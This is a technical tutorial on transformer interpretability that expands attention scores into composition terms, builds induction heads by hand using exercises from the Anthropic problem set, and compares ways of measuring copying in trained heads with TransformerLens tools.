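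### Expanding the scores of a second-layer head

To follow Q- and K-composition, we have to expand the attention scores as well as the logits. Let $o_i^h$ be the output of first-layer head *h* at position *i*. Leaving out the scaling, the score of a second-layer head is

$$s_{ij} = \Big(e_i + \sum_h o_i^h\Big)^T W_{QK} \Big(e_j + \sum_g o_j^g\Big)$$

The destination and source sides each have 13 terms, one for the embedding and one for the output of each of 12 heads. Multiplying them out gives 169 terms: 1 that compares two embeddings, 12 with Q-composition only, 12 with K-composition only, and 144 with both. There are also 169 paths to the logits, but that count comes from 13 options in each of two layers rather than 13 on each of two sides. In a three-layer model the two counts differ, with $13^3 = 2{,}197$ paths to the logits and $169^2 = 28{,}561$ terms in the score of a third-layer head.

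Elhage and colleagues write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. The first part gives the movement of information on the query side, the second gives the movement on the key side, and *W* compares the results. The term with K-composition through head *h* is $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^h \otimes W$, or in ordinary sums

$$e_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j^h = \sum_k A^h_{jk}\; e_i^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^h e_k$$

Now let *h* be a previous-token head that puts all its attention on position $j-1$. Only one term of the sum remains, $e_i^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^h e_{j-1}$. This part of the second-layer head's score for position *j* compares the destination's token with the token before *j*. If $W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E$ has large entries on its diagonal, this term is large when those two tokens are the same.

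An induction head needs exactly this comparison. Nanda's example is a text in which "James Bond" has appeared and the present token is "James" again. The head should attend to "Bond", because the token before it was "James", and then predict "Bond". Comparing the embeddings of "James" and "Bond" can't tell the head that one followed the other earlier in this text. A first-layer head has only the tokens and their positions to compare, so it takes a second layer to make the match. (The next section builds a working version.)

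Terms with both kinds of composition allow longer matches. If the query carries the token before the destination and the key carries the token two places before the source, the head can match one more token of the repeated sequence. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of their two-layer models do this, because they have a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token.

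### Why attention patterns can mislead

Researchers had already criticized treating attention weights as a measure of how much each token matters to the output. Elhage and colleagues say that, for attention-only models, path expansion shows when this reading works and how it can fail. It works for a head acting on its own in a one-layer model, where the head can only move information about the source token, but each kind of composition can make it fail.

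With V-composition, a head can receive information from a token it doesn't attend to. For example, "in" attends to "Tower" and receives information that depended on "Eiffel". With K-composition, a head can attend to a token because of a neighbouring token. The induction head attends to "Bond" because "James" comes before it, though the head gives little attention to "James" itself. With Q-composition, a head can attend to a token because of the text before the destination.

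The previous-token head is even easier to misjudge. It attends to neighbouring tokens, which looks simple, but the induction head can't find its target without it. Demidov and Goswami mix up the two heads in their intuitive explanation, where the previous-token head searches the text for an earlier copy of a token. Their more technical account further down correctly has the induction head do this matching through K-composition.

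Gradients don't necessarily solve the problem. Some methods use them to judge a token's importance by how much the output changes when the token's vector changes slightly. When a head gives a source half its attention, that weight changes with the source's score at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At 99 per cent, the rate is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. An induction head that gives one source nearly all its attention would therefore make the preceding "James" look unimportant, even though the match depends on it.

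An attention pattern doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Nanda describes another way to build an induction head in models like GPT-2. A first-layer head attends from the second "James" to the first and copies that token's position. The later head's query shifts this position forward by one, so the head attends to "Bond". The later head's attention pattern is the same either way, but here it depends on Q-composition.

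### Too many paths, and the MLP layers

According to Dong and colleagues, a model with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer has $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths that pass through exactly *l* heads. The total over all values of *l* is $(H+1)^L$. The table compares the two-layer model with one that has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 Small without its MLP layers.

| Heads on the path | 2 layers | 12 layers |
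|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 | none | 380,160 |
| All paths | 169 | about 23 trillion |

Most of these paths may not matter. Dong and colleagues infer from their collapse theorem that networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths, since a long path tends to give every token nearly the same vector. Elhage and colleagues found little use for virtual heads in a small two-layer model, but speculate that they matter more in larger ones. An ordinary head, with 64 dimensions and one attention pattern, has more capacity than it needs for a small job such as noting whether a text is in the past or present tense, and a virtual head could do that job with less. Counting paths doesn't show which view is right, because the count includes every path, however weak. Layer normalisation also makes paths harder to compare, because it rescales them by different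 amounts depending on the layers they pass through.

MLP layers are a more basic obstacle. We can expand the input to an MLP neuron into paths, just like the logits, but we can't expand its output the same way because the activation function is nonlinear. Suppose one head contributes 1 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1. The total is 0, and GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, outputs 0. Applying GELU to each contribution separately gives about 0.84 and −0.16, which sum to 0.68. The neuron's output is not a sum of separate effects from the two heads, so a path can end or begin at an MLP layer but can't run through it.

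In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this by replacing the MLP layers with a trained approximation made of "features", units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognizable concept. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. The virtual weight between two features is then a sum over every path through output-value matrices and skip connections. One backward pass through the model computes this sum without listing the paths. In an 18-layer model, the best version of the approximation matched the original's most likely next token on only 50 per cent of test prompts, though the test excluded prompts where the original was more than 80 per cent confident.

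The sum doesn't show which heads carried the information, and separating it by head brings back the exponential number of paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream in terms of features at every layer, so that each connection between features passes through at most one head. They then expand attention scores as above, with features in place of first-layer heads. The drawback is that connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. Their expansion also accounts for each score separately, but the softmax makes the attention to each token depend on the scores of the others. Explaining why a head attended to one token can therefore require checking why it didn't attend to the others.

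## Building attention heads by hand

Alongside the article by Elhage and colleagues, Anthropic published a problem set in which students choose a head's weights themselves instead of training a model. Its creators explain on the Transformer Circuits Thread, which hosts both documents, that the exercises helped their own understanding. Writing down individual parameters forced them to face confusions that a general explanation can hide.

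*I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a similar experience. Its writer had read an illustrated guide and still couldn't tell how a query differed from a key, so they spent an evening setting every weight of a GPT-2-style model by hand to make it predict a simple sequence, and it worked.

### The warm-up questions

The warm-up starts with a single head. Students name the matrices that control reading ($W_V$), writing ($W_O$) and attending ($W_Q$ and $W_K$), rewrite the head using only $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, and give the rank of each product. In the first exercise the heads have four internal dimensions, so each product has rank at most 4.

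The last warm-up question is how to interpret $W_V^2 W_O^1$ and its singular values for two heads in different layers. This matrix contains the virtual weights for V-composition. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are zero, the second head's values contain nothing that the first head wrote, while two non-zero singular values mean that they contain two independent dimensions of the first head's output.

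The sizes of the singular values of $W_V^2 W_O^1$ can change even when what the heads compute doesn't. For example, doubling $W_O^1$ and halving $W_V^1$ leaves the first head's output unchanged but doubles every singular value. The number of non-zero singular values stays the same. A student who wants to compare sizes should use the full product $W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1$, which doesn't depend on how each head divides its weights between $W_V$ and $W_O$.

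### Exercise 1: two heads, two jobs

The residual stream in Exercise 1 has 16 dimensions, numbered from 0, and two heads in successive layers both attend to the previous token. The aim is to move some information two tokens forward without dedicating a whole head to this.

Head 1 copies dimensions 0–3 of the previous token to dimensions 8–11. If *I* is the 4 × 4 identity matrix and each 0 is a 4 × 4 block of zeros, then

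$$W_V^1 = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_O^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Head 2 copies three more dimensions of the previous token, plus one that head 1 wrote. One solution reads dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 and writes them to dimensions 12, 13, 14 and 15. Multiplying out each head's output-value matrix gives a 16 × 16 table with four 1s and zeros elsewhere.

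| | Reads from source | Writes to destination | Position of the 1s (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{OV}^1$ | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | (8, 0), (9, 1), (10, 2), (11, 3) |
| $W_{OV}^2$ | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 12, 13, 14, 15 | (12, 4), (13, 5), (14, 6), (15, 8) |

The product $W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1$ has a single 1, in row 15 and column 0. In the text "red green blue", head 1 copies dimension 0 of "red" into dimension 8 of "green". Head 2 then copies dimension 8 of "green" into dimension 15 of "blue". So "blue" holds one number from "red", although neither head attended from "blue" to "red".

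The sum $W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2$ describes what moves by one token, and it has eight 1s. The 1 in row 15, column 8 copies dimension 8 of the previous token's embedding. If the embeddings leave dimensions 8–15 empty, as the exercise seems to intend, that entry moves nothing. Seven dimensions then arrive from one token back and one from two tokens back, which is why the problem set describes the heads as using 7/8 of their capacity for one task and 1/8 for the other. A student who only counts 1s will get eight and one, which doesn't match those fractions.

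"Capacity" here means value dimensions, and each head has four. The fractions count information by where it ends up. Moving the number from "red" two tokens uses one value dimension in each head, but the number's stop at "green" also counts towards the one-token task. The two tasks can share capacity because they use the same attention patterns. If the second task required head 2 to attend elsewhere, no choice of $W_V$ and $W_O$ would let them share it.

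Many other answers are correct. According to the published solution, $W_V^2$ needs one 1 in a column that matches a row head 1 writes to, and three 1s in columns that match rows it doesn't write to. The warm-up question gives a quick way to check this. In the solution above, $W_V^2 W_O^1$ is a 4 × 4 matrix with a single 1, so its singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and exactly one dimension passes between the heads.

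A single attention head can look two tokens back, as a virtual head can. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* compares a single head that does this with the previous-token head of a small two-layer model.

### Exercise 2: finding a position by rotation

In Exercise 2, students build the kind of induction head that relies on a copied position. The method is called pointer arithmetic because the later head adds one to the position it receives.

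This requires a way to write positions as vectors that a matrix can shift. The exercise uses pairs of cosines and sines. For position *n*, one such pair is

$$p_n = (\cos \alpha n,\; \sin \alpha n)$$

The pair $p_i = (\cos(\alpha i), \sin(\alpha i))$ encodes position $i$ like a clock hand that turns by an angle $\alpha$ for every token. Two positions have the dot product $p_i \cdot p_j = \cos(\alpha(i-j))$, which is largest when $i = j$. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both extract this pair unchanged, each token attends most to itself.

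The head attends to the previous token instead if $W_Q$ turns the hand back by one step. The query at position *i* becomes $p_{i-1}$, and the score is $\cos(\alpha(i-1-j))$, which is largest at $j = i-1$. Turning the keys forward by one step works just as well. Both solutions have the same $W_{QK}$, a rotation by $\alpha$, so someone marking the exercise should compare answers by their $W_{QK}$. Elhage and colleagues point out that a suitable rotation can select any other distance.

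A single pair of coordinates isn't enough for a longer text. If the hand turns by 1 radian per token, it makes almost a full turn after six tokens, so a token six places before the target scores 0.96, against the target's 1. Adding a slower hand, which turns by 0.1 radians per token, changes the totals to 1.79 and 2. Scaling up the weights to make all scores 25 times larger widens this gap to about 5, which gives the target about 200 times as much attention as that token. The heads in this part of the exercise have four-dimensional queries and keys, enough for exactly two such pairs.

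### Induction by moving a position

The early head must find an earlier copy of the present token. Matching the content of the tokens isn't sufficient, because the best match for any token is itself. The solution uses eight dimensions, four for content and four for position, and subtracts the position match:

$$s_{ij} = c_i \cdot c_j - \beta\, p_i \cdot p_j$$

Here $c_i$ contains the main components of the token's content, $p_i$ now contains both pairs of position coordinates, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the head avoids its own position. Nearby tokens have similar position codes, so the penalty also applies to them, and a copy two tokens back is harder to find than one further away.

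The head then copies the earlier token's position code into an unused part of the residual stream. This code serves as an address, which other kinds of head don't need to copy. Through Q-composition, the later head reads the address into its query, rotates it forward by one position, and compares it with the position of every source token.

The text "A B C A" is short enough to work through on paper. If positions are numbered from 0 and the hand makes a quarter turn per token, the four position codes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At the last A, the early head attends to the first A and copies its code, (1, 0). The later head turns this into (0, 1), the code for B's position, and takes its dot product with each of the four codes. If the head multiplies these dot products by 5, the scores are 0, 5, 0 and −5, and B gets 0.987 of the attention.

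The later head can attend to the wrong positions when the current token has two earlier copies. Suppose the current token is at position 10, with copies at positions 2 and 6, and the early head divides its attention equally between them. It then writes the average of the two addresses. For the slow hand above, this average points to position 4, so the later head attends most strongly to position 5 instead of positions 3 and 7. Adding the fast hand doesn't fix this example, because positions 2 and 8 then get the highest scores. A code with more speeds can separate the two addresses, but it needs more dimensions.

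Pointer arithmetic is a classroom device, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) also reports evidence of it in GPT-2.

### When positions aren't in the stream

A head can copy a token's position only if $W_V$ can read it from the residual stream, which isn't possible in many models. Rotary encoding, for example, represents position by rotating the queries and keys, without changing the residual stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained also keep positions out of the stream. In both designs, a head can attend by position but can't copy it.

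In Exercise 3, students therefore build induction by K-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) writes out both methods in terms of token and position codes, which shows that the methods swap the roles of these codes.

| | Pointer arithmetic (Q-composition) | Exercise 3 (K-composition) |
|---|---|---|
| First head attends by | token | position |
| First head copies | position | token |
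| Second head's query | position of the earlier copy, moved forward by one | present token |
| Second head's key | source's position | token before the source |
| Needs positions in the stream | yes | no |

K-composition also handles repeated matches. If the current token occurred twice before, the two tokens that followed it both carry a correct label, so the second head can attend to both.

The same model can contain both pointer arithmetic and K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, and *Talking Heads* (2024) studies K-composition in GPT-2 between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5.

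A transformer can recover token positions that were left out of its stream. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs a three-layer induction circuit for a transformer with no position encoding. The first layer uses an MLP and a special token at the start of the text to work out each token's position, and writes it into the stream. The second layer is a previous-token head, and the third does the matching. A deeper model could therefore, in principle, use pointer arithmetic on positions it had worked out itself.

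### "A B C A", weight by weight

Exercise 3 uses a vocabulary of four tokens and a residual stream with 12 dimensions, split into three blocks of four. Dimensions 0–3 hold the current token as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1, 0). Dimensions 4–7 will hold the previous token and dimensions 8–11 the prediction.

Head 1 attends to the previous token. Its queries and keys use the quarter-turn position code from above, which the model adds only when it computes them. If the head multiplies its dot products by 10, the previous token gets more than 0.999 of the attention. The head then copies the token from dimensions 0–3 to 4–7:

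$$W_V^1 = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_O^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ I \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Head 2 compares the destination's own token with the token before each source. Its query reads dimensions 0–3, and its key reads dimensions 4–7 and multiplies them by 5. It copies the source's own token into the prediction block:

$$W_Q^2 = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_K^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 5I & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_V^2 = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_O^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I \end{bmatrix}$$

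These matrices leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, which is 2 here. A student who includes it in the code should replace 5 with 10.

The first A has no previous token, so we assume for now that head 1 writes nothing there. The table gives the scores and attention weights when head 2 attends from the last A.

| Source | Own token (0–3) | Previous token (4–7) | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
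| Position 0 | A | empty | 0 | 0.007 |
| Position 1 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| Position 2 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| Position 3 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

B gets an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98, because it is the only token that follows an A. Its score doesn't depend on which token B is. Olsson and colleagues observe the same about induction heads in general, whose attention to a source token depends on what came before it and hardly at all on the token itself.

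Multiplying across the two layers shows the match in the weights:

$$W_{QK}^2 W_{OV}^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 5I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 5I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

On the token dimensions, the product of $W_{QK}^2$ and $W_{OV}^1$ is 5 times the identity, so every token scores 5 against itself and 0 against any other. This is the "same token" comparison that an induction head needs. Neither matrix makes this comparison alone, because $W_{OV}^1$ only shifts a token to another block and $W_{QK}^2$ compares two different blocks. The heads interact purely through K-composition, since $W_K^2 W_O^1$ is $5I$ while $W_Q^2 W_O^1$ and $W_V^2 W_O^1$ are zero.

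The problem set can mislead students by describing the second head as using the copied information to construct both "queries and keys". In this minimal version, only the keys should use it. If the query also read dimensions 4–7, the last A's query would match tokens that follow a C, so the last A would attend to itself.

### Details that break the circuit

An attention weight of 0.98 gives B a probability of only 0.47 if the unembedding simply reads dimensions 8–11, because B's logit is then 0.98 and the others are close to 0. Multiplying $W_O^2$ by 10 raises the probability to more than 0.999. The separate prediction block also matters, because if head 2 wrote to dimensions 0–3 with its original weights, the A already there would give A a slightly higher logit than B.

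The assumption about the first A is false for a real attention head. The first token has to give all its attention to itself, so head 1 copies A into dimensions 4–7 of position 0, and the first A looks as if it followed another A. Head 2 therefore gives it the same score as B, and each gets just under half the attention. The last A also gets a small share, which tips the prediction slightly towards A.

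A special token at the start of the text solves this. The fourth vocabulary item can be used as this token, and head 1's position code then needs five steps to a full turn. The first A now has a start token before it. B gets 0.97 of the attention, a little less than before because there is one more source.

The start token can also take up head 2's attention when the current token has no earlier copy. At C, for example, all the scores are 0, so the head spreads its attention evenly and adds a useless mixture of tokens to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained induction heads attend to the start token in such cases and do nothing. We can build this in by having each row of $W_K^2$ add 2.5 times the start token's coordinate and removing that coordinate from $W_V^2$. At C, 0.80 of the attention then goes to the start token, which adds nothing to the prediction. However,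 B's share of the attention at the last A falls to 0.91.

Longer texts need stronger weights. With 999 other tokens scoring 0, a score of 5 would give B only 13 per cent of the attention. B needs a score of about 10.8 to get back to 98 per cent.

Students can also change one half of the circuit without changing the other. If they replace the $5I$ in $W_K^2$ with a matrix that also gives a high score to pairs of similar tokens, Head 2 will find approximate matches but still copy exactly what followed them. A 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread article describes a trained head that works like this on rhyming text. The head matches line endings by their sound, and its output-value side copies a line break just as a literal induction head would.

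### Drawing the circuit

Demidov and Goswami recommend Callum McDougall's illustrated walkthrough of the whole process and call it a key resource for understanding induction heads. The circuit is well suited to a diagram because each position has its own residual stream, divided into blocks like those above, and arrows can show which block a head reads and which it writes.

In a drawing of "A B C A", one arrow carries A from the first position into the "previous token" block at B. Head 2's query comes from the token block at the last A, and its key comes from the "previous token" block at B. A final arrow carries B from its token block to the prediction block at the last A. The drawing makes it obvious that the key and the value come from the same position but different blocks, which is hard to see in a plot of attention weights.

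The diagram for pointer arithmetic has the same final arrow, but the first head's arrow now runs from the first A to the last A and carries a position.

### What a construction proves

The weights above show that an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head in each can carry out induction. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves a general version of this that isn't limited to the four-token vocabulary used here.

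A construction can't show that nothing simpler would do, which takes a separate argument. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that two layers are necessary because B and the second A have no information in common at the start. The argument assumes ordinary attention. Olsson and colleagues also designed a "smeared key" model, in which each key is a mixture of the token's own key and the previous token's:

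$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(a))\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the number *a*, and $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. When the fraction is close to 0, B's key is almost entirely A's, and a single layer can do the matching. So induction needs a shifted key, which a previous-token head has to supply in an ordinary transformer.

Setting these weights by hand doesn't show that training would find them. Demidov and Goswami summarize research by Aditya Singh and colleagues, who divided an induction circuit into three parts. One attends to the previous token and copies it, another matches queries to keys, and the last copies the answer to the output. We can set all three at once by hand, but gradient descent has to improve each while the others are still poor. Suppose head 1 writes nothing to dimensions 4–7 and head 2 doesn't read from them. A small change to $W_O^1$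 or $W_K^2$ alone has no effect on head 2's attention, so the gradient through this connection is zero for both. Real training starts from random weights, so there is already a weak connection for gradient descent to strengthen.

In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), a two-layer model trained on artificial text learned similar heads. Its first-layer head always attends to the previous token, and its second-layer head attends based on what the first one copied. The model's counterpart to the shift from dimensions 0–3 to 4–7 is a "remapping" by $W_O^1 W_V^1$, which gives a copied token a different vector from the one it has at its own position.

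But the hand-built circuit has far more dimensions relative to its vocabulary than a trained one. With one-hot vectors, GPT-2's vocabulary would need 50,257 dimensions in each block, and each head would have to be just as wide. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has only 768 dimensions, and each head has 64. The LessWrong post *How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?* argues that the usual explanation is incomplete because a head this narrow can't easily copy every possible token without loss.

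The post considers two ways a model might handle limited space in the residual stream. It might keep separate blocks and compress the tokens in them, compressing A more heavily than B. Or the first head might subtract A at B's position, leaving B − A in the stream. The second head would then copy this difference to the last A, where adding it gives A + (B − A) = B. This would save space and remove the competing A from the prediction.

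Tests on a small two-layer model supported neither idea very well. They measured how much more strongly the model predicted B after A when "A B" had appeared earlier in random text than when the same text was shuffled. The effect was high for almost every token, but its size varied greatly. If the compression of B were the limiting factor, the choice of B should have mattered more than the choice of A, and it didn't. Tokens with output vectors similar to B's also became more likely, by roughly half as much as B itself. This can't happen in the one-hot circuit, where no token is more similar to B than any other.

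## Reading a trained head from its weights

The heads in the last section were easy to read because someone had chosen every entry. Gradient descent sets the entries of a trained head, so a student has to work out what the two products do. The student can do this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

### Both circuits in one picture

A trained head is much easier to read from its weights when the vocabulary is tiny. One example is a transformer with one attention layer, a single head and no MLP layer, trained to output the largest number in a list of up to six integers from 0 to 63. Its residual stream and its head both have 32 dimensions. Each full circuit is a 64 × 64 table, which a student can plot as a grid of 4,096 colored cells.

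The first plot of the full QK circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, shows no clear pattern. The model adds a position vector to each embedding, and this formula leaves it out. Only the prediction at the last position matters, so the student can add the last position's vector on the destination side and the vector for some position *j* on the source side:

$$(e_a + p_{\text{last}})^T\, W_{QK}\, (e_b + p_j)$$

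For lists of two, this plot has a clear gradient. The score rises with the source integer *b*, whatever integer *a* is at the last position. The plot of the full OV circuit has a bright diagonal, so attending to an integer raises that integer's logit the most. Together, the two plots explain the model. Given the list 35, 14, 47, 61, 38, 54, the last position attends mainly to 61, and the head then raises the logit of 61.

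The gradient also has to be steep enough. Suppose the head adds the same amount to the logit of any integer it attends to and changes no other logit, and ignore the direct path. In the list 46, 41, 41, the contributions from the two copies of 41 add up, so 46 gets the highest logit only if it receives more than twice the attention of each 41. Its score must therefore be higher by more than ln 2, or 0.69. A list of six can contain five copies of the second-largest integer, which raises the required gap to ln 5, or 1.61. If every integer needs this gap over the one below it, the scores of 0 and 63 must differ by about 101. The student therefore has to check the numbers in the plot as well as the order of its colors.

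The OV plot must have some non-zero entries off the diagonal, although this calculation assumes zeros there. A table with equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 64, but a head with 32 dimensions can only produce a table of rank 32 or less.

### 2.5 billion entries from 6.4 million numbers

At four bytes each, the 2.5 billion entries in the full OV circuit of one GPT-2 Small head would fill 10 gigabytes, and all 144 heads would need about 1.5 terabytes. Grouping the matrices in pairs avoids this:

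$$W_U W_{OV} W_E = (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)$$

The first factor is 50,257 × 64 and the second is 64 × 50,257. Together they have 6.4 million entries, which take up 26 megabytes.

The FactoredMatrix class in the TransformerLens library stores a product in this form and can calculate its norm, eigenvalues and singular values without multiplying it out. According to the class's reference page, *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, the full product is "expensive to compute" and can use a lot of graphics memory. When a student multiplies the stored product by another matrix, the class keeps the narrowest dimension between the two factors.

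The TransformerLens demo notebook shows this with a random 5 × 2 matrix times a random 2 × 5 matrix. For the 5 × 5 product, an ordinary eigenvalue routine returns −1.62, 1.04 and three numbers smaller than a millionth, which are rounding errors. FactoredMatrix returns only the first two.

It relies on the shortcut mentioned earlier for $W_{OV}$, that swapping the two factors keeps the non-zero eigenvalues. The proof is short. Call the factors *A* and *B*, and suppose that $BAv = kv$ for some non-zero number *k* and non-zero vector *v*. Then

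$$AB(Av) = A(BAv) = k\,(Av)$$

so $Av$ is an eigenvector of *AB* with the same eigenvalue. ($Av$ can't be zero, because then $kv$ would be zero too.) The same argument works with *A* and *B* swapped. For the full OV circuit, *BA* is $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 × 64. Elhage and colleagues report that choosing the right algorithm for such matrices can turn a painfully slow job on a graphics processor into an instant one on an ordinary processor.

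Eigenvalues only summarize the matrix, so students should also look at some of its entries. They can pick 200 tokens at random, take the matching rows of $W_U W_O$ and columns of $W_V W_E$, and multiply these to get a table of 40,000 entries. If the tokens are in the same order on both sides, a copying head produces large values on the diagonal. A random sample is better than the corner of the matrix, which FactoredMatrix has a shortcut for viewing, because GPT-2's first 256 tokens are single bytes, not words.

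A sample of 200 tokens makes a head look better at copying than it is. Each token is compared with 199 others instead of 50,256, and the tokens most similar to it, such as the same word with a capital letter, are probably missing.

### Counting the tokens that a head copies

The top-1 score measures copying over the whole vocabulary. It is the share of tokens that, when the head attends to them, raise their own logit more than any other token's. By chance, a token would come first about once in 50,000 tries. The top-5 score only requires a token to be among the five whose logits rise the most, which allows for variants that differ in capitalization or a preceding space.

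Mihonarium, a GitHub user, published a short script in 2023 that calculates both scores. It finds the largest entry in each column and checks whether that entry's row number equals the column number. The script builds the whole table and deletes it after each use to free memory. A student whose computer has less memory can process 1,000 columns at a time, which takes 200 megabytes.

The row and column axes are easy to mix up in this search because their meaning depends on the convention. With column vectors, the source tokens are in the columns. In TransformerLens's row convention, the same circuit is $W_E W_V W_O W_U$, and the source tokens are in the rows. Searching along the wrong axis instead finds which source token raises a given output token the most, and the resulting score still looks plausible. Mihonarium's plots seem to have their axis labels swapped, with "Output tokens" on the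 axis for source tokens. This is hard to notice on a plot of a copying head because the diagonal looks the same either way.

The top-1 score also gives every token equal weight, so oddities in GPT-2's vocabulary such as "RandomRedditor" count as much as "the". A head that scores 50 per cent might therefore copy nearly all the tokens in ordinary text, or far fewer than half.

### Adding two heads before scoring them

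Some heads copy better as a pair. Mihonarium adds the output-value matrices of two copying heads, numbers 4 and 10 in the second layer of a small model, and examines the sum. Two heads with the same attention pattern affect the model only through this sum, so they can act as one larger head. Two induction heads that attend to the same tokens come close to this. If their patterns differ, the sum doesn't describe anything the model computes.

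The sum is itself a factored product:

$$W_O^a W_V^a + W_O^b W_V^b = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^a & W_O^b \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} W_V^a \\ W_V^b \end{bmatrix}$$

The output-value matrices of two heads, each of rank 64, add up to a single product with a middle dimension of 128, so the sum can have rank 128. It does so only if the heads read from independent directions and also write to independent directions. If the two heads are identical, the sum still has rank 64.

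A higher rank doesn't guarantee a higher top-1 score. In principle, even rank 2 could give a perfect score. Suppose each token is a unit vector in the plane, at its own angle, and the entry for two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. Each token's entry with itself is then 1, and its entry with any other token is smaller. But with 50,257 vectors evenly spaced around the circle, the entry for a token and its nearest neighbor is smaller by less than one part in 100 million.

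A token's lead over its closest competitor grows with the number of dimensions. If each token has a random direction and scores 1 against itself, its closest competitor typically scores about 0.5 in 64 dimensions and about 0.36 in 128. The model's embedding and unembedding constrain which directions a trained head can use.

Mihonarium's script can estimate how well a single head could do under that restriction. It keeps the model's embedding and unembedding fixed and trains a new $W_O$ and $W_V$ of rank 64 purely to copy. Training runs for 120,000 steps, each with 1,024 random tokens, and the script calculates the scores over the full vocabulary every 5,000 steps. These scores are a useful comparison for a trained head, which may do other things besides copying.

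### Eigenvalues as a measure of copying

An eigenvector of the full OV circuit is a weighted combination of tokens. For example, plural nouns might have positive weights and singular nouns negative ones. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination, so plurals make plurals more likely. Elhage and colleagues therefore use positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying, which can involve more than single tokens. In slightly larger models, they often found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

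The TransformerLens notebook turns the idea into a score:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum, so a purely imaginary pair adds nothing. A random matrix should score near 0, since positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common. The random 5 × 5 matrix above scores −0.22, but with only two non-zero eigenvalues, its score depends heavily on chance.

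The notebook takes a few seconds to calculate the score for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, first from $W_{OV}$ alone and then from the full OV circuit. The two scores are highly correlated, with a few outliers that the notebook doesn't explain. The hand-built induction head from the previous section shows how much the two can differ. It copies a token into a separate block of the residual stream, so all the eigenvalues of its $W_{OV}$ are zero and the score from $W_{OV}$ is undefined. The unembedding reads that block, so the full OV circuit is the identity matrix and its score is 1. Some of GPT-2's outliers may have a similar explanation.

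Even for the full circuit, positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying. Here are three possible circuits for a vocabulary of two tokens, with the source token in the columns:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P^T = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

| | Eigenvalues | Eigenvalue score | Diagonal | Top-1 |
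|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 1, 2 | 1 | −1, 4 | 2 of 2 |
| $P^T$ | 1, 2 | 1 | −1, 4 | 1 of 2 |
| $R$ | 1, −3 | −0.5 | −1, −1 | 2 of 2 |

*P* has a perfect eigenvalue score, yet attending to its first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues warn that such matrices exist. The other token's logit falls by 3, though, so the first token still becomes more likely, and it counts as copied under the top-1 score.

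$P^T$ is a clearer failure. It has the same eigenvalues and diagonal as $P$, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Of these measures, only the top-1 score distinguishes $P$ from $P^T$, so only that score changes when a student mixes up rows and columns.

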